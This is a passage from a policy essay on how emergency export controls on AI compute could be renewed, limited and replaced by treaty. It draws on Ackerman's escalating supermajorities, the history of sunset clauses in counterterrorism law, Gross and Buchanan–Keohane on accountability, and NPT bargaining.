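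Ackerman wants the thresholds to rise because people get used to emergencies. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency every year by simple majority, and when he wrote, the country had been under one since its founding. An 80 percent majority is very hard to hold together for long in a divided society. A president who knows this will use the power more carefully to keep the votes. Legislators who dislike the emergency can support it at the start, when it would pass anyway, and later say they have been patient long enough.

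Suppose that 190 affected states vote on whether supplier states may keep controlling compute, and that the supplier states have no vote because they hold the power. Ackerman's thresholds would then work like this:

| Extension | Approval needed | Votes needed | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than 50% | 96 | 95 |
| Second | 60% | 114 | 77 |
| Third | 70% | 133 | 58 |
| Every later one | 80% | 152 | 39 |

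This would give affected states much more say than they have now, though a state that voted no would still live under rules it had rejected. It would also give small groups a lot of power. The 54 African members of the United Nations could not block the third extension by themselves, but they could block the fourth. So could the world's 39 least populous countries, which together have well under 1 percent of its people. One remedy is to count people as well as states, as the European Union does for many decisions. But if renewal also needed the support of states with 65 percent of the world's population, India and China together could block it.

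Some governments that believed the danger was real might still threaten to vote no to get cheaper chips. Supplier states could also buy votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent on average while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. A secret ballot would discourage this because buyers couldn't check how a government had voted, but it would also keep that information from the government's own citizens.

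Votes are also a weak check if the voters don't know the facts. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document, and let them run a public inquiry afterwards. For compute, the states most sceptical of the controls could choose the inspectors who examine the evidence, because those states would have good reason to look for exaggeration.

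Ackerman designed this system for terrorism, which he thinks does not threaten the existence of stable democracies. He expects the need for emergency powers to fade as people calm down, but the danger from AI may keep growing. If METR's doubling time holds, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would roughly triple in the six months it takes to reach the 80 percent threshold. The rising threshold could then end the controls just as they became most necessary. A growing danger could also produce better evidence, and therefore more votes for renewal, if the evidence is public and governments have time to study it. Yearly renewals would therefore probably suit compute better than renewals every two months.

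Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. The objection is even stronger for compute. Any supplier states powerful enough to need this check could also refuse it. They would probably accept it only if they needed something from the affected states in return.

### Do expiry clauses work?

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, it attached an expiry date to sixteen of the new surveillance powers so that lawmakers would reconsider them once they were calmer. But in July 2005 the House passed a bill that removed the dates from almost all the controversial powers, as JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006) recounts. The law Congress passed in 2006 made fourteen of the sixteen permanent.

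*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces the remaining two provisions and a third that Congress added in 2004. They let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone, demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, and watch foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Congress extended them at least eight times, once for only about five weeks. They lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the attacks, but investigators could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

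The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was set to expire in six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concludes that expiry clauses make harsh laws last longer. Legislators who worry about a harsh bill vote for it because it is supposed to be temporary, and then nobody seriously reconsiders it. She thinks people overestimate how much will have changed by the expiry date and forget how strongly a president shapes counterterrorism policy. Supplier states could benefit from the same effect. Malaysia might resist a one-year licence rule less than a permanent one, even if both ended up lasting twenty years.

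Later events offer more support for expiry clauses. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was using one of the expiring powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later the power lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it with new limits. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that the deadline forced Congress to act and that the programme might otherwise have survived intact. The leak and the deadline both seem to have mattered, because the leak gave the programme's opponents an argument and the deadline meant that the power they opposed would end if Congress did nothing.

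In June 2026 Congress also let Section 702 expire. This law had allowed American agencies to collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. Attempts at a short extension had failed amid opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). More than a month later, lawmakers were in no hurry to revive the law, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). It is less clear how much surveillance stopped, because people disagreed about what a lapse would change (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*, 2026).

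Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues for expiry dates by examining laws without them. In 2001, Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and set no end date. Presidents later used that authorisation against the Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have led Congress to pass a narrower authorisation.

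An expiry date alone seems to do little, but it can help people who already want change, have new information and can block a renewal. Affected states want change but have no votes in Congress. Section 702 allowed surveillance of foreigners, yet much of the opposition to it came from Americans whose messages the agencies had also collected. Few Americans would have a comparable reason to object to a rule that kept chips out of Malaysia. An expiry date in American law would therefore protect Malaysia much less than an expiry date on Malaysia's own consent.

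### If renewal fails while the danger is real

Suppose that 140 of the 190 affected states want to keep the controls. That meets a 70 percent threshold but falls 12 votes short of an 80 percent one, so the controls lapse. Under Ackerman's design, the threshold would come back down on the same schedule, and two months later 133 votes could restore the controls. A two-month gap might be tolerable between terrorist attacks, but it is dangerous for AI because even a fairly small data centre could pass the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in less time.

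A better design would remove the controls one at a time. If a vote to renew the ban on chip sales failed, buyers could get chips again, but they would still have to report large purchases and admit inspectors. Those milder measures could continue with a simple majority, since they do less harm and are harder to abuse. States would vote on each measure separately, so no state would have to accept a ban on chip sales to keep the inspections.

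Chips could enforce the expiry date. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would disable a country's chips unless several parties kept approving them, which would discourage the country from leaving the agreement. Engineers could instead try to design a lock that opens on a set date unless enough governments renew it. The supplier states would then have to win a vote to keep the restriction, and couldn't keep it by ignoring a losing vote. But a dangerous developer could wait for the date. This would therefore suit limits on ordinary customers better than an order to stop a particular training run.

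A supplier state could still plead necessity to justify stopping a particular training run after the general controls had lapsed. But even if no legal plea is available, a government that expects everyone to die is unlikely to refrain from acting because the vote to renew the controls fell one short of the required 152.

### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues that officials in an extreme crisis may sometimes act outside the law if they openly admit it. The public then decides whether to approve what they did or hold them liable. Because officials can't be sure of approval, they have a reason not to break the law unless they think they must. Gross hopes this will protect the law in the long run, because judges won't have to stretch it to cover whatever officials did.

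Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861. He enlarged the army without authority from Congress, then asked for its approval, which Congress gave that August.

Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue will create panic to win approval and then keep ruling without law. This risk is serious, but it is smaller if the officials act once and then stop, so Gross's approach fits the shutdown of a single training run fairly well. The supplier state would publish its evidence, admit that it had violated another country's rights, and accept responsibility for the damage. Gross's approach fits a licensing system badly, because lawbreaking that continues every day for ten years is no longer an exception.

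The other problem is who gives the approval. Gross has in mind a public judging its own officials. If Washington disabled a data centre in Johor, American voters could forgive the president for breaking American law, but they couldn't forgive him on Malaysia's behalf. Malaysia would have to be able to refuse forgiveness, and a vote of the other affected states might show whether its refusal was reasonable. A supplier state that asked only its own citizens would be asking people who were protected by the shutdown and lost almost nothing from it.

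### Evidence beforehand and a review afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose that a government planning a preventive war must first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It must also present its evidence to the Security Council and agree beforehand to an impartial review after the war. The reviewers would judge whether the government's statements had been accurate and its actions proportionate. The government would face penalties if they had not been, while the states that had opposed the war would face penalties if it turned out to be justified. If the Council turned the government down, it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

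This is a good answer to the problem that Iraq's missing weapons exposed, because it penalizes both exaggerating a danger and ignoring one. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply, disputes their argument for preventive war. Compute controls usually involve no force, so a government could use the procedure for chips even if the reply is right about war.

Reviewers could do part of their job better for AI than for weapons. If a supplier state stops a training run, it can preserve the partly trained system, and experts from several countries can later test it in a sealed facility. They might find that it could break into well-defended networks, or that the whistleblower was mistaken. But if an official refuses a licence, the system never exists and there is nothing to test. The review therefore works better for narrow emergency actions than for broad controls.

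If a state wrongly opposed action and this led to human extinction, nobody would be left to punish it. Reviewers could penalise such states only after a near miss or a smaller disaster. They should also judge a government by what it knew at the time. A government that said its evidence was uncertain and turned out to be wrong has not been dishonest, and punishing it would discourage others from giving honest warnings.

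The penalty has to outweigh what a dishonest government could gain. Suppose that cutting off a rival's data centres on a false pretext would be worth $2 billion to a supplier state, and reviewers would expose the pretext 60 percent of the time. The penalty must then be more than $2 billion / 0.6, or about $3.3 billion, for the lie to lose money on average.

### Who could make a supplier state pay?

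In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government, and never received the compensation.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipate both problems. The Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. A government could also put money into an escrow account, held by a third party, before it acts. They cite the agreements that ended the Iranian hostage crisis in 1981 as a precedent. But the account that guaranteed payment to American claimants held Iranian money, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. The precedent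 shows that a strong state can make a weaker one put up a deposit, whereas affected states would need to get a deposit from a stronger one. The United States would also have to agree to give up its veto on the review and its penalties.

The other supplier states are better placed to enforce a penalty, because the United States can't control the whole supply chain alone. The Netherlands and Japan could announce that they will match American controls only while Washington pays the deposit and accepts the reviewers' findings. If Washington refused, ASML could keep selling whatever Dutch law allowed, unless the MATCH Act had become law. But allies may be reluctant to confront the country that defends them, especially on behalf of Malaysia.

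Some affected states have leverage. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth minerals, which many industries need, and used the restrictions to bargain over American export controls. But China would have had that leverage whether or not the American controls were justified, and Barbados has nothing comparable. Without a review that the stronger states have agreed to respect, compensation is likely to go to the countries that can retaliate.

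### Replacing the emergency with a treaty

Supplier states could end the emergency by agreeing with affected states on permanent rules, as governments did for damaged tankers in the 1969 Intervention Convention. The permanent controls might look similar to the emergency ones, but the affected states that joined would have agreed to them.

Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, later explored arrangements in which a government agrees in advance that others may intervene on its territory under certain conditions. Malaysia could similarly agree, in return for a secure supply of chips, that inspectors from several countries may pause a training run that fails a published safety test. Washington would no longer need an emergency to justify the pause, since Malaysia would already have consented.

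Treaties are slow to ratify, but governments can apply one provisionally while their parliaments consider it. They did this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. This shows that a provisional treaty can work but needs a deadline if it is meant to be brief.

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to the agreement they propose. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems. A vote on renewing emergency controls could depend on meeting deadlines for steps like these. Supplier states might have to publish a draft treaty before the first renewal and start negotiating with affected states before the second. If they missed a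 step, the strictest controls would end even if the danger remained, because the supplier states would not have used the extra time for its intended purpose.

Supplier states also have selfish reasons to negotiate. If algorithms keep improving at the current rate, in three years training a given system will take one twenty-seventh as much computing as it does now, and China may be making better chips of its own. Access to American chips would then be worth less in a bargain. The supplier states could trade that access now for inspections and safety rules, which might remain useful after the chip controls had stopped working. They also need help they can't easily compel, such as Malaysia's help in enforcing the American chip rule.

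Washington also has strong reasons to delay. A treaty needs the votes of 67 American senators if all 100 are present, while the Commerce Department can publish a chip rule and put it into effect the same day. American companies may also like the advantage the controls give them. A firm expiry date would help overcome these reasons, particularly if the Dutch and Japanese governments put the same date in their own export rules. Washington could then no longer assume that the existing arrangement would continue if the talks failed.

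The treaty shouldn't simply make the emergency powers permanent, and supplier states shouldn't threaten to cut off chips to states that refuse to sign. International law voids a treaty that a state obtains by threatening force, but it has no clear rule against economic pressure. A treaty signed under threat of a chip cutoff might therefore be legally valid but poor evidence of consent. Maintaining a basic supply of monitored computing power during the talks would make it easier for governments to refuse.

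The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the length of an agreement matters. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. That gave countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power in 1995. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised further steps towards disarmament and a treaty banning nuclear tests. The test ban treaty was finished in 1996 but has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Because the extension was indefinite, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. Affected states negotiating over compute would do better to agree to ten years at a time.
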